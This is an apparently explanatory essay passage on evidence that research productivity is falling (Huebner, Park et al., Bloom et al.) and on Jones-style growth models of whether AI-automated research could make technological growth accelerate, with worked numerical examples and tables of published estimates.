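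Huebner recognised that much of the population growth was in poor countries that contributed little new technology. He therefore also calculated the number of US patents granted to US residents per capita. This rate peaked in 1916 and then declined overall, though it rose noticeably in the 1990s.

A chronicle published in 2004 would also miss recent work whose importance was not yet clear. In 1987, for example, Japanese biologists noticed strange repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. These sequences, now called CRISPR, did not become the basis of a gene-editing tool until 2012. Such delays could exaggerate the decline in the last few decades of the data, but they can't explain a fall that began in the nineteenth century.

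Huebner's projection that technology would reach 90% of its limit by 2018 can't be tested directly, because nobody can measure how much remains to be invented. Extending the chronology by the same standards wouldn't reveal that limit. Productivity offers a rough comparison. Going from 85% to 90% in 14 years means growth of about 0.4% a year, slowing to about 0.3% on the way to 95% over the next 20. American TFP growth rose after 2019, from 0.6% to 1.0% a year. TFP and lists of events measure different things, so this increase doesn't refute Huebner's forecast, but it doesn't support it either.

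His patent series has held up less well. It peaked at under 400 patents per million people, but in 2019 American inventors received about 167,000 patents, or roughly 500 per million, according to the US Patent and Trademark Office. Changes in patent law and business strategy may account for much of that increase, but if they do, patents per head were never good evidence that technology was nearing its limit.

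Huebner's other interpretation was that innovation was approaching a limit of the human brain. He thought AI, better brains or tools for filtering information might then reverse the decline. His data can't distinguish between the two interpretations, so someone who accepts his figures could still expect intelligence amplification to speed innovation up again.

### Less disruptive papers and patents

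Citations can be used to judge discoveries without relying on a historian's list. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) applies a citation-based index of disruption to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The idea is that a disruptive discovery makes earlier work less relevant, so later researchers cite the discovery without citing what it was built on. If a discovery consolidates earlier work, they tend to cite both.

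To calculate a paper's index, the researchers looked at later papers that cited it or any of its references within five years. Each later paper scored +1 if it cited only the original paper, −1 if it cited both the paper and its references, and 0 if it cited only the references. The index is the average of these scores. For example, if four later papers cite only the original, two cite both and four cite only its references, the index is (4 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.2.

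Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 for papers in the social sciences and from 0.36 to about zero for those in the physical sciences. For patents, the average fell between 1980 and 2010 by amounts ranging from 79% in computers and communications to 92% in drugs and medicine. Verbs such as "produce" also became less common, while verbs such as "improve" became more common. But the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly constant. The average fell because researchers published many more works that were not disruptive, so it does not by itself show a decline in major discoveries.

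In *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues argued that missing data had produced the trend. If a database records no references for a paper, it cannot show later papers citing those references, so any later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. They checked the original documents and found that most of the papers and patents recorded without references did have them. The share of these faulty entries fell over time, and the average index fell with it.

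The effect can be large. Suppose 20% of entries wrongly score 1 and the rest average 0.05, for an overall average of 0.24. If better records reduce the faulty share to 2%, the average drops to about 0.07, a fall of more than 70% even though the research has not changed. The critics also found that randomly reshuffled citations reproduced the decline as long as the faulty entries remained.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust evidence for declining disruptiveness* (2025). They reported that the decline remained statistically significant when they excluded works without recorded references, and that it also appeared in the critics' regression model. They objected that the critics' database had nearly three times as many works without recorded references as theirs. This is a reasonable defence of the direction of the trend but a weaker one of the original percentages, because with millions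 of papers even a small decline can be statistically significant.

Longer reference lists are a separate problem because they push the disruption index down even if discoveries are just as original as before. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) pointed out in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* that a paper with more references has more opportunities to cite both a discovery and its predecessors.

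### Waves in the text of patents

In *Measuring technological innovation over the long run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) compared the wording of about nine million US patents going back to 1840. A patent scored highly if its text was unlike that of earlier patents but similar to that of later ones, which suggests that it introduced something new that other inventors took up. The method gives more weight to terms that were rare when the patent appeared. Because it doesn't use citations, it also works for old patents that list none.

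The economists classed the top-scoring 10% as breakthroughs and divided their number by the US population. They found three waves rather than one peak followed by a long decline. The first came in the mid- to late nineteenth century, the second in the 1920s and 1930s, and the third after 1980. The third began when productivity growth was weak, more than a decade before the revival of 1995–2004. Firms may have needed that time to put computers to use.

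Language and the quality of scanned text change over the decades, so the economists removed year-to-year differences in the average score before identifying breakthroughs. The index can therefore show when unusually many patents stood out, but not whether the typical patent had become less original. So the three waves are compatible with some decline in the average paper or patent, but they are hard to reconcile with Huebner's single peak.

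There is good evidence that productivity growth slowed after about 1973, since the slowdown appears in several datasets and in both TFP and output per hour. Whether people have become less inventive is still disputed. Productivity also depends on how quickly firms adopt inventions and how much of the economy those inventions affect, and some more direct measures of inventiveness show a decline while others don't.

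## Why does each advance take more research than before?

US productivity growth has slowed since the early 1970s, even though the country now does far more research. Each researcher therefore appears to add less to growth than before. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) looked for this pattern in computer chips, farming, medicine, individual firms and the whole economy, and found it almost everywhere. Their 2017 working paper gives detailed estimates for each field.

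### How to measure the productivity of research

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort as the number of researchers that a research budget could pay for, which they calculate by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. Otherwise, higher salaries would look like more research. If spending rises from $10 million to $100 million while the yearly wage rises from $50,000 to $250,000, effort only doubles, from 200 researchers to 400.

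Research productivity is the growth that each unit of effort produces:

research productivity = growth rate of technology ÷ research effort

If technology grew by 2% a year with 200 researchers and still grows by 2% with 400, research productivity has halved. Many growth models assume that research productivity stays constant, so a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate indefinitely. Bloom and colleagues tested that assumption.

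For the US economy, they measured technology by TFP and effort by national spending on "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development (R&D). Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold, or by 5.1% a year (5.3% in the paper's summary table). Most of the fall reflects the rise in effort, since TFP growth fell by less than half. At this rate, the US has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth from slowing. The measure of effort is rough, because it includes spending on films and music and leaves out foreign research that American firms learn from. But such flaws would have to be enormous to account for a 23-fold increase.

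A national total can still make research look less productive than it is. If an economy has ten times as many researchers but also makes ten times as many products, each product has as many researchers as before, and research on each one may be as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues therefore also examined single technologies, where growth in the number of products can't distort the result.

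### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for nearly half a century. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by about 6.8% a year between 1971 and 2014. The size of the fall depends on which companies and which research are counted. Bui (2025) collected alternative estimates in a slide presentation on the article, and they range from a 5-fold to a 26-fold fall for the industry. For Intel alone, which was a very young company in 1971, the fall is 347-fold.

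For crops, the measure of technology was yield per acre. Between 1969 and 2009, research to improve seeds grew about 6-fold for wheat and 23-fold for corn, but yields did not grow any faster. Estimates of research productivity can depend heavily on which research is counted. In corn, it fell by 9.9% a year counting only seed research, and by 6.2% counting research on crop protection, such as pesticides, as well. In cotton, adding crop protection research changes a fall of 3.4% a year into a rise of 1.3%, the one clear exception among the case studies.

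Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity in medicine by estimating the years of life saved by falling death rates from a disease and dividing them by the number of scientific publications or clinical trials on it. For each cancer trial, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but just over one year by 2006. However, research productivity in cancer had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and over the whole period it fell by only 0.6% a year when measured by all publications. Trials are a questionable measure of research effort, because researchers may run more of them for reasons unrelated to how hard a disease is to treat.

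The firm-level results cover listed US companies and use growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker as a stand-in for innovation. Among 469 firms with data for three decades, research productivity measured by sales fell 9.2-fold. That figure excludes decades in which a firm's sales shrank. When the economists included such firms and counted any growth below 1% a year as 1%, they still found a 7.9-fold fall. These results are less convincing than the chip data, since a firm's sales growth can slow because most of its potential customers have already bought its product. But the finding doesn't depend on dividing budgets by wages. According to Bui, the published article includes a test on manufacturing firms that counts scientists directly, in which research productivity fell by 6.0% a year.

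### Why the estimates for chips and the economy differ so much

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, so it may seem that ideas for better chips have become harder to find than other ideas. But chips also improved far more quickly. A fairer comparison asks how much harder research became for a given amount of progress. The fishing-out effect, β, measures this:

β = yearly fall in research productivity ÷ yearly growth rate of technology

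For chips, β is about 7 ÷ 35, or 0.2. For the US economy, where TFP grew by about 1.5% a year, it is 3.4. The 2017 paper gives these estimates:

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9% to −6.2% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −7.3% to −4.4% | 3.8 to 6.3 |
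| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1% to −3.3% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Listed firms | Three decades | −14.5% to −4.5% | 0.9 to 1.8 |

There is no β for medicine because the medical results are in years of life, not percentages.

Each time chip density doubles, the industry needs about 15% more researchers to keep density growing at the same rate, because the β for chips is 0.2. For the whole economy, where β is 3.4, keeping TFP growing at the same rate takes more than ten times as many researchers each time TFP doubles. If research effort grew by 5% a year, technology could keep growing by 25% a year with the β for chips, but by only about 1.5% with the β for the economy.

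Any forecast of what smarter research would achieve depends on which value of β it assumes. Someone who expects AI research to resemble chip design will predict far more progress from the same increase in effort than someone who expects it to resemble the economy as a whole, even if both expect equally capable AI. There is also no reason to assume that β is the same for all technologies. Greater intelligence could bring rapid progress in fields where β is low but barely affect the growth rate in fields where it is high.

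Part of the gap may come from the units. A chip with twice as many transistors is not necessarily twice as useful. If a tenfold increase in usefulness took a ten-billion-fold increase in density, usefulness would grow at only a tenth of the rate of density. The β for useful computing would then be 2, even though the chips and the researchers would be the same. The low β for density is therefore a reason to expect denser chips, but a much weaker guide to how quickly people will benefit from them.

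If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers will achieve slower and slower growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) describes this as the historical pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required more and more research.

### Does progress have to be exponential?

Bloom and colleagues treat a constant percentage improvement as a constant flow of ideas. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the 2017 paper, asked why that should be the benchmark. If a fixed team adds the same amount to technology every year, the growth rate falls, but the team has not obviously got worse at research. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

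The objection matters more in some fields than in others. At 1.5% a year, TFP nearly triples in seventy years, so counting the units of TFP that each researcher adds, instead of the percentage, reduces the 41-fold fall to about 14-fold, still a very large decline. For chips, counting units turns the decline into a rise. Density rose roughly three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the number of transistors that each researcher added to a chip rose more than 100,000-fold. The objection doesn't apply to the medical results, which already count years of life and mostly show a decline too.

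Neither benchmark is the correct one for every purpose. But anyone who asks whether the growth rate will rise has to measure percentages.

Mistakes in measuring growth are less likely to overturn the finding that research productivity is falling. The economists reply, in Bui's summary, that research effort typically doubles every 10 to 15 years, so research productivity could be constant only if the true growth rate had doubled just as often. Official statistics may well understate growth by a percentage point a year, but a constant error like that wouldn't hide a growth rate that kept doubling.

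### Easy ideas and long apprenticeships

The ratio of growth to research effort has fallen, but the measurements do not show why. The simplest explanation is that researchers try cheap and promising approaches first, so the ideas that remain are harder to find. This fits the fall across such different fields, but the evidence is indirect because other causes would also lower the ratio. The temporary rise in cancer research productivity suggests that a field can get easier before it gets harder, perhaps because a new method makes more easy ideas available. The essay *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* accepts that ideas get harder to find, but argues that people also get better at finding them, and that the growth rate depends on the balance between the two.

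Another explanation is the burden of knowledge. As a field advances, newcomers have more to learn before they can add anything. They start later, or they specialise more narrowly and need colleagues to cover the rest. Bloom and colleagues cite a 2009 study by the economist Benjamin Jones, who found, as this explanation predicts, that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age and that research teams had grown.

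Late starts alone can't explain much of the decline. A researcher who begins at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses an eighth of a career, which is tiny next to a 41-fold fall. Narrow specialisation could have a larger effect, because a team may have nobody who knows enough to see how two distant results fit together, but that effect is harder to measure.

Intelligence amplification would have different effects under these two explanations. The burden of knowledge comes from the limits of human learning, so a mind that learned faster and forgot less would reduce it, and an AI could pass what it had learned to any number of copies. If the remaining ideas are harder to find, a smarter mind would still find them sooner than a person, but it would also use up the easier ones sooner.

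### Duplication and incentives

More researchers may also duplicate each other's work. If ten laboratories race to develop the same drug, nine may add little, even though all ten count as research effort. The duplication effect, λ, measures how much simultaneous research adds. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of ideas when λ is 1, but increases it by only about 41% when λ is 0.5.

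The estimates of β in the table assume that λ is 1, so they include any effect of duplication as if it were fishing-out. If λwere 0.5, the β for the US economy would be about 1.7 instead of 3.4. The two effects are hard to separate in the data because research effort and the level of technology rose together. The distinction would matter if research effort jumped, for example because companies could run millions of AI researchers. Duplication would reduce the benefit immediately, whereas fishing-out would reduce it only as technology advanced.

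Researchers may also have weaker incentives to do the most valuable work. Bui suggests that companies do some research mainly to build up patents that keep competitors out, that regulation has made approval more expensive, and that spending has shifted from basic to applied research. He offers no evidence for how much each contributes. Regulation could explain part of the fall in medical research productivity, but it less obviously explains why transistors have become harder to shrink.

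### Are ideas or growth getting harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues infer the flow of ideas from growth, so anything that prevents a good idea from raising output will look like a shortage of ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of a better seed that farmers don't buy because they haven't heard of it or consider it too risky. Yields would stagnate even though the research succeeded.

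Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to separate the two steps by comparing research with patents, and then patents with growth, in 45 years of data on US firms. Patents per unit of research input had risen on average. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in labour productivity, and this relationship had stayed fairly steady. But the growth that patents did not account for had declined.

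In an earlier version of the study, which Asterisk describes, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending was 50% higher than in 1977, but it varied too much for the economists to be sure that it had risen at all. Breakthrough patents per dollar of research had tripled, according to the text-based index that also shows a wave of breakthroughs after 1980. Asterisk therefore attributes the slowdown to markets. It cites one study finding that less productive firms had gained market share from more productive ones, and another finding that lagging firms had become slower to catch up with industry leaders. Nobody has established why either change happened.

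This seriously challenges the view that researchers have run short of ideas, though patent counts also depend on law and business strategy. The study also found that the average stock-market value of a patent had fallen. Asterisk takes this as a sign that markets reward good technology less than they used to, but we'd also expect it if the typical invention had become less important.

Market competition also can't easily explain the results for chips, because transistor density is a physical property that doesn't depend on which firm gains market share. In the economy as a whole, research productivity had already fallen about fivefold between the 1930s and the 1960s, before the patent data begin. Weaker competition may have contributed to the slowdown since then, but it is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

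The two studies also conflict less than their titles suggest. Fort and colleagues link productivity growth to growth in patenting. If a firm has to keep increasing its patenting to keep its productivity growing, and each patent takes about as much research as before, the firm has to keep increasing its research. Steady growth would then require ever more researchers, even if each was as inventive as before.

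The cause affects what AI could achieve. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if low gains per researcher are the main constraint, the right response is to add more and better researchers, and AI could supply them in huge numbers. If the main constraint is instead that good inventions don't spread easily, many of the additional ones wouldn't either, and patents could rise much faster than productivity.

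## What does a one-time gain in research intelligence do to growth?

A one-time gain in research intelligence would speed up technological progress at first. Whether growth stays faster depends on how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. In the growth model that best fits the evidence on research effort, the speedup fades even if researchers keep all their new ability.

### An equation for new ideas

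The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a model in which new technology depends on research effort and on the technology that already exists. In the notation now common, the central equation is:

yearly gain in technology = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is research effort, and δ is the productivity of each unit of effort. As before, λ is the duplication effect and β the fishing-out effect. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

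growth rate of technology = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Existing technology gives researchers better tools and more knowledge to build on, but it also means someone has already found the easier ideas. If β is 1, these two effects cancel out, and a research team of fixed size adds the same amount to technology every year. If β is below 1, the team's yearly additions grow, and if β is above 1, they shrink. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), Jones puts β for the US economy at about 3, assuming that λ is 1. Each doubling of technology then cuts the team's yearly additions to a quarter of their previous size and technology's growth rate to an eighth of its previous level.

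### Romer against Jones

An earlier model gives research a much more lasting influence. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, in effect set β to zero and λ to 1:

growth rate of technology = δ × H

Here H is the human capital in research, meaning researchers' education and training rather than their number. In Romer's model, doubling H permanently doubles the growth rate. Romer argued that an engineer today gets more done than an equally educated one did a hundred years ago, because she can use solutions found since then. In the model, this advantage grows in exact proportion to the level of technology, so a fixed research team can sustain the same percentage growth forever.

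Romer acknowledged how much depends on that proportion. He wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model", and that only evidence could settle whether research opportunities were running out. He chose the assumption partly because it simplified the algebra and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were declining.

With β above zero, as in Jones's model, a lasting rise in research effort raises the growth rate only for a time. Faster growth uses up the easier ideas sooner, which gradually cancels the increase in the growth rate. The level of technology stays permanently higher than it would otherwise have been, which economists call a level effect. A growth effect is a permanent change in the growth rate. If the number of researchers grows by n% a year, growth eventually settles at λn/β. Neither δ nor the initial number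 of researchers appears in that formula, so making every researcher ten times as productive would not change the long-run growth rate.

American history fits Jones's model better than Romer's. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) noted that the share of American workers doing research and development had tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than 0.75%. The share of adults who had finished high school rose from under 25% in 1940 to over 80% in 1993. Under Romer's equation, growth should have risen substantially. But income per person had grown by about 1.8% a year for 125 years, with no lasting acceleration.

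Some economists tried to preserve the growth effect with models in which research spreads over more and more products. As Jones explained in *Growth* (1998), the number of researchers per product then stays constant as the population grows, so growth doesn't accelerate. Raising the share of people in research still raises growth permanently, and making every researcher more productive could do the same. But this result requires the number of products to rise exactly in proportion to population, and β must still be zero for each product. Bloom and colleagues found a positive β in most single technologies, which is evidence against this version too.

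### A tenfold gain, worked through

The following figures are an illustrative calculation, not a published estimate. Suppose that λ is 1, β is 3, research effort is constant and technology grows by 1% a year. Set the level of technology to 1 at the start, so that δL is 0.01. The equation becomes:

yearly gain in A = 0.01 ÷ A²

This is easier to solve for the cube of A. When A rises by a small amount, its cube rises by 3A² times that amount, and 3A² × 0.01 ÷ A² is 0.03. The cube therefore rises by 0.03 every year, whatever the level of technology. After t years:

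without amplification: A³ = 1 + 0.03t, and the growth rate is 1% ÷ A³

If intelligence amplification multiplies effective research effort by ten, δL becomes 0.1:

with amplification: A³ = 1 + 0.3t, and the growth rate is 10% ÷ A³

| Year | Technology without amplification | Growth rate | Technology with amplification | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00% | 1.00 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.87% | 1.36 | 4.0% |
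| 10 | 1.09 | 0.77% | 1.59 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 1.17 | 0.63% | 1.91 | 1.4% |
| 30 | 1.24 | 0.53% | 2.15 | 1.0% |

Growth jumps to 10%, then falls back to 1% over the next thirty years. By then the remaining ideas are ten times as hard to find, which cancels the researchers' lasting tenfold gain in effectiveness. An economist who began collecting data in year 1 would see only a long slowdown, although even then growth is nearly twice what it would have been without amplification.

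If the amplification ends in year 30, perhaps because a government bans the technology behind it, effective effort falls to a tenth of its previous level. Growth falls in proportion, from 1% to 0.1%, which is less than a fifth of the 0.53% it would have been without any amplification.

This happens because ten times the effort makes the same history happen ten times as fast. In 30 years, people reach the technology they would otherwise have reached in 300, and they also face the problems of year 300. When the amplification ends, they have to tackle those problems with ordinary minds.

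They still have more advanced technology, at a level of 2.15 instead of 1.24. The unamplified path would need another 270 years to reach 2.15. The gain in intelligence therefore sped up growth at first, then led to a long decline in the growth rate and, once withdrawn, left growth slower than if the gain had never happened. Throughout, the level of technology never fell below that of the unamplified path.

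Holding research effort constant keeps the example simple but makes it somewhat pessimistic. If effort instead grew just fast enough to sustain 1% growth, growth with the amplification would be about 1.6% after thirty years and would eventually settle at 1%. Ending the amplification in year 30 would cut growth to about 0.16%. Growth would then recover as research effort grew, but would take about 66 years to get halfway back to 1%.

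### How long the acceleration lasts

The length of the acceleration depends heavily on β. Jones calculated how long growth would take to fall halfway back to a long-run rate of 1%:

| β | Starting from 2% growth | Starting from 4% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 203 years | 112 years |
| 1 | 41 years | 22 years |
| 3 | 14 years | 7 years |
| 5 | 8 years | 4 years |

A larger burst of growth fades faster because it uses up ideas faster. By the same formula, if β is 3, growth that starts at 10% would fall halfway back to its earlier rate in about three years.

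If β in the worked example were 0.2, the estimate for the density of computer chips, growth would still be about 6% after thirty years and would take 450 years to return to 1%. Technology would by then have risen 100,000-fold instead of 2.15-fold. People living through the first few decades could hardly tell this level effect from a permanent acceleration.

A series of smaller gains can also keep growth above its long-run rate for decades. By Jones's rough accounting, American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950, and only 0.3 points of that came from population growth, the one source that could in principle continue indefinitely. The rising share of people in research contributed 0.7 points and longer schooling 0.5. A better allocation of resources, including less discrimination in hiring, added 0.3, and a larger share of people in work added 0.2. Jones made some bold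 assumptions to get these numbers, including how strongly research effort affects income, and he called the figure for better allocation very uncertain.

But the general point does not depend on the exact split. Years of schooling can't exceed a lifetime, and the share of people working in research can't exceed 100%. If Jones is right, much of what looked like a normal growth rate came from a long run of one-time gains. To sustain that rate, each new gain would have to arrive before the effect of the last one faded.

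Ordinary human talent may still offer large gains of this kind. Jones estimated that the world had fewer than ten million full-time researchers, or one or two for every thousand people. If economic development in countries such as China and India eventually tripled that number, income per person would end up about 1.4 times as high as otherwise. A sevenfold increase would make it about 1.9 times as high. If half of the effect arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth, which is valuable but modest compared with the predictions of the singularity hypothesis.

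### Where intelligence enters the equation

The worked example multiplied "effective research effort" by ten without specifying how greater intelligence would do that. Greater intelligence could enter the equation as extra researchers (a higher L), more output per researcher (a higher δ), or access to ideas that others could not reach (a lower β).

Treating intelligence as extra researchers is the most cautious choice, because any duplication then reduces the gain. Jones's 2002 model takes this approach, weighting each researcher by human capital and then applying λ to the total. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers would raise growth from 1% to only about 3.2%. This approach is reasonable for many copies of one AI system, since copies with the same training may well pursue the same approaches.

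A higher δ avoids that loss. If every researcher produces ten times as much, growth rises from 1% to 10% whatever the value of λ. Faster thinking has this effect if experiments speed up too, because the same researchers then do ten years of work in one, with no added rivals. With λ at 0.5, the estimate of β falls from 3 to about 1.5. By the time growth returned to 1%, technology would have risen about 4.6-fold with the higher δ, but only 2.15-fold with the extra researchers.

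The effect of better thinking is harder to model than that of faster thinking. A better researcher might avoid duplication by choosing a neglected problem, or might solve the same popular problem a little sooner than everyone else. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord notes that recent models of AI research often track the efficiency of AI systems, and so the amount of AI labour, because intelligence is hard to measure. He suggests that such models give something of a lower bound, since AI systems could work on becoming more intelligent as well as more efficient, but he considers the lack of models of intelligence itself an important gap.

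Past improvements in δ would also affect estimates of β. Bloom and colleagues measured effort roughly as the number of researchers. If each researcher also became more capable, for example through better computers, the difficulty of finding ideas would have risen faster than they estimated, and the effect of a new gain in intelligence on growth would fade sooner.

A single gain in research intelligence, whether through L or δ, speeds up growth only temporarily as long as β stays above zero. Growth would remain faster only if the quality of researchers kept rising. Jones doubts that education can achieve this. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive, twenty years make her considerably more productive than someone with none, but the next generation gets the same advantage from the same twenty years. For quality to grow exponentially, a child whose parents had twice as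 much human capital would have to learn twice as much per hour, and Jones sees essentially no evidence for that.

Romer gave a related reason why human skill is limited. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and each person's skill is lost when they die. A design can be copied almost for free and outlives its inventor. A trained AI system is closer to a design, although every copy needs a computer to run on. The limits on human learning are therefore weak evidence that machine ability must also level off. Whether AI systems could keep improving their own ability is a separate question.

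Access to otherwise unreachable ideas is the most favourable case, but only if it lowers β. If the tenfold gain also reduced β from 3 to 1, growth would still start at 10% but would take ninety years to return to 1%, and technology would have risen tenfold by then. If β fell to zero, the model would become Romer's and growth would stay at 10%.

A new tool could also make new ideas available without lowering β. Researchers would find the first of them easily, but the rest would become harder to find, just as earlier ideas did. The effect would be much like a one-time rise in δ. The microscope, for example, let biologists see things that no amount of cleverness had revealed, but we can't infer from that alone whether it slowed the rate at which later discoveries in biology became harder to make.

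*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models AI as a tool for combining ideas from distant fields. Such combinations are more likely to fail than familiar ones, but they bring larger advances when they succeed. More AI makes them easier and at first encourages firms to attempt them. But it also helps competitors, so each successful invention earns profits for less time before another replaces it. Under some conditions, firms therefore return to safer combinations of similar ideas once automation passes a certain level. Growth may still rise because innovations arrive more often, but it slows in some simulations. The model does not estimate how common either outcome would be.

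Early evidence is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite Hill and Stein, who found that basic research shifted towards proteins of previously unknown structure after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. They also cite Hao and colleagues, whose study of scientific papers linked AI use to a 4.6% narrowing in the range of topics studied. Neither finding measures β. A lower β would slow the decline in research productivity over many years, while a burst of discoveries soon after a new tool arrived could equally come from a higher δ. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, Fernald and Jones (2014) treated the shape of the equation as a fundamental uncertainty about future growth.

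## When would smarter research make research smarter still?

A single gain in research intelligence speeds up growth only for a while, because researchers use up the easier ideas. Growth could keep speeding up if every advance in technology also supplied more or better researchers. AI makes that conceivable, since better AI software can do more of the work of improving AI software. But research effort would have to outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas, and current estimates are too uncertain to show whether it would.

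### The condition for acceleration

In the Jones model, the growth rate of technology is δ × L^λ × A^(−β), and the number of researchers, L, comes from outside the model. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on AI software. A now stands for the efficiency of that software, or how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. If computing power, C, stays fixed, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips:

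L = C × A

Putting this into the equation gives:

yearly gain in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Better software now raises its own growth rate by supplying more researchers and lowers it by making the remaining ideas harder to find. The size of the first effect depends on λ, and the size of the second depends on β. If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as the software improves.

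The return to research, r, is the ratio λ ÷ β. It is roughly the number of times technology doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If r is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last, so growth slows. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, so growth accelerates.

Here is an illustrative calculation in which λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year:

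| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Second | 2 years | 1 year | 0.71 years |
| Third | 4 years | 1 year | 0.50 years |
| Fourth | 8 years | 1 year | 0.35 years |
| Fifth | 16 years | 1 year | 0.25 years |
| All five | 31 years | 5 years | 2.8 years |

If r is 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 3.4 years, much as in Chalmers's speed explosion. Real software would reach some limit first.

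Evidence that r is below 1 would count against an acceleration, but feedback that weak can still produce a large gain. With r at 0.5, five doublings take 31 years. They would take about 512 years if the number of researchers stayed fixed and growth started at the same rate.

The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply it accelerates. If λ were 0.5 and β were 0.25, r would still be 2, but each doubling would take 84% as long as the one before it, instead of 71%.

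Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* points out that AI improving AI is only one example of a positive feedback loop. Such loops can also produce steady growth, as in Kurzweil's model of computing.

Progress could also jump without accelerating afterwards. When AI first takes over a field of research, a huge number of new researchers may start work at once. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separates this initial speed-up from what follows. If the loop is too weak, progress then slows again, as it does after any other one-time gain in research intelligence.

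### Estimates for software

For the whole US economy, r is about 0.32, far too low for acceleration. This assumes λ is 1 and β is 3.1, the central estimate in the published version of Bloom and colleagues' study. For computer chip density, β is 0.2, so r is 5. Whether the loop accelerates depends on r for AI software, which is harder to estimate because the field is young and AI companies publish little about their research.

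In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied how much less computing power newer versions of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, needed to play at the same level between 2013 and 2024. They estimated r at 0.83, slightly too low for acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compared this result with estimates by Eth and Davidson (2025), by Ho and Whitfill (2025), and from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), and added a new one:

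| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

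Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. The agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not fully independent. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* says that it and Eth and Davidson's paper both draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, which appear to come from the same work as the chess estimate.

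One difficulty is deciding what counts as research effort. Erdil and colleagues note that for chess, researchers could count only the people who work on the leading programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count can grow much faster than the broad one, which makes r look lower.

Leaving out the computing power that researchers use for experiments can make r look too high. Tadepalli compares about 1.33 doublings of efficiency a year with about 1.24 doublings of staff at leading AI companies, which gives an r of about 1.07. If computing power makes up half of research effort and grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the world's AI chips, then research effort doubled about 1.48 times a year and r is about 0.9. This reasonable change in what counts as effort would mean fading growth instead of acceleration.

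It is also hard to estimate λ and β separately, because US research effort and TFP have risen so closely together. Erdil and colleagues calculate that nearly seventy years of data carry about as much information on the separate values as three independent observations would. They couldn't rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that research effort, as economists had measured it, had no effect on TFP. Few people would conclude from this that research is useless, but confidence in the model has to come mainly from other evidence. For most kinds of software, there is even less data.

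### Adding up the loops

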